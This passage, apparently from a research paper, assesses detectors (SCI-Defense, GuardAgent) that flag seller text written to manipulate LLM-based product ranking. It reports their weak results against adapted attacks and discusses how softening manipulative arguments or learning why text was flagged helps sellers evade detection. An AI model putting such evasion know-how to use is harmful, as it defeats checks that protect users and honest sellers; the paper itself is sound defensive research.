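Neither SCI-Defense nor GuardAgent has been tested against texts optimised to evade it. Attackers in other fields have repeatedly defeated detectors by designing attacks specifically against them, and inserted text can deceive LLM judges too, as Nimase and colleagues point out. The closest tests used the shortened CORE texts and the mild mixture of devices, which GPT-4o-mini wrote under instructions to avoid sounding manipulative. SCI-Defense blocked 25 of the 197 successful attacks that used the shortened texts and none of the six that used the mild mixture.

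Adapting a text to avoid detection makes it less effective, because the arguments that make it easy to flag also help it rank. Shortening CORE's texts cut their rate of reaching the top three by almost two-thirds. A detector can therefore reduce manipulation even when it catches few of the sellers who adapt, as long as every milder version is also less effective. The block of repeated query terms shows that this loss of effectiveness isn't guaranteed.

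Honest sellers need to know why their text was flagged in order to contest a demotion, but the same explanation helps manipulative sellers adapt. For example, a seller who learns that a comparison with a rival caused the demotion can soften the comparison and try again.
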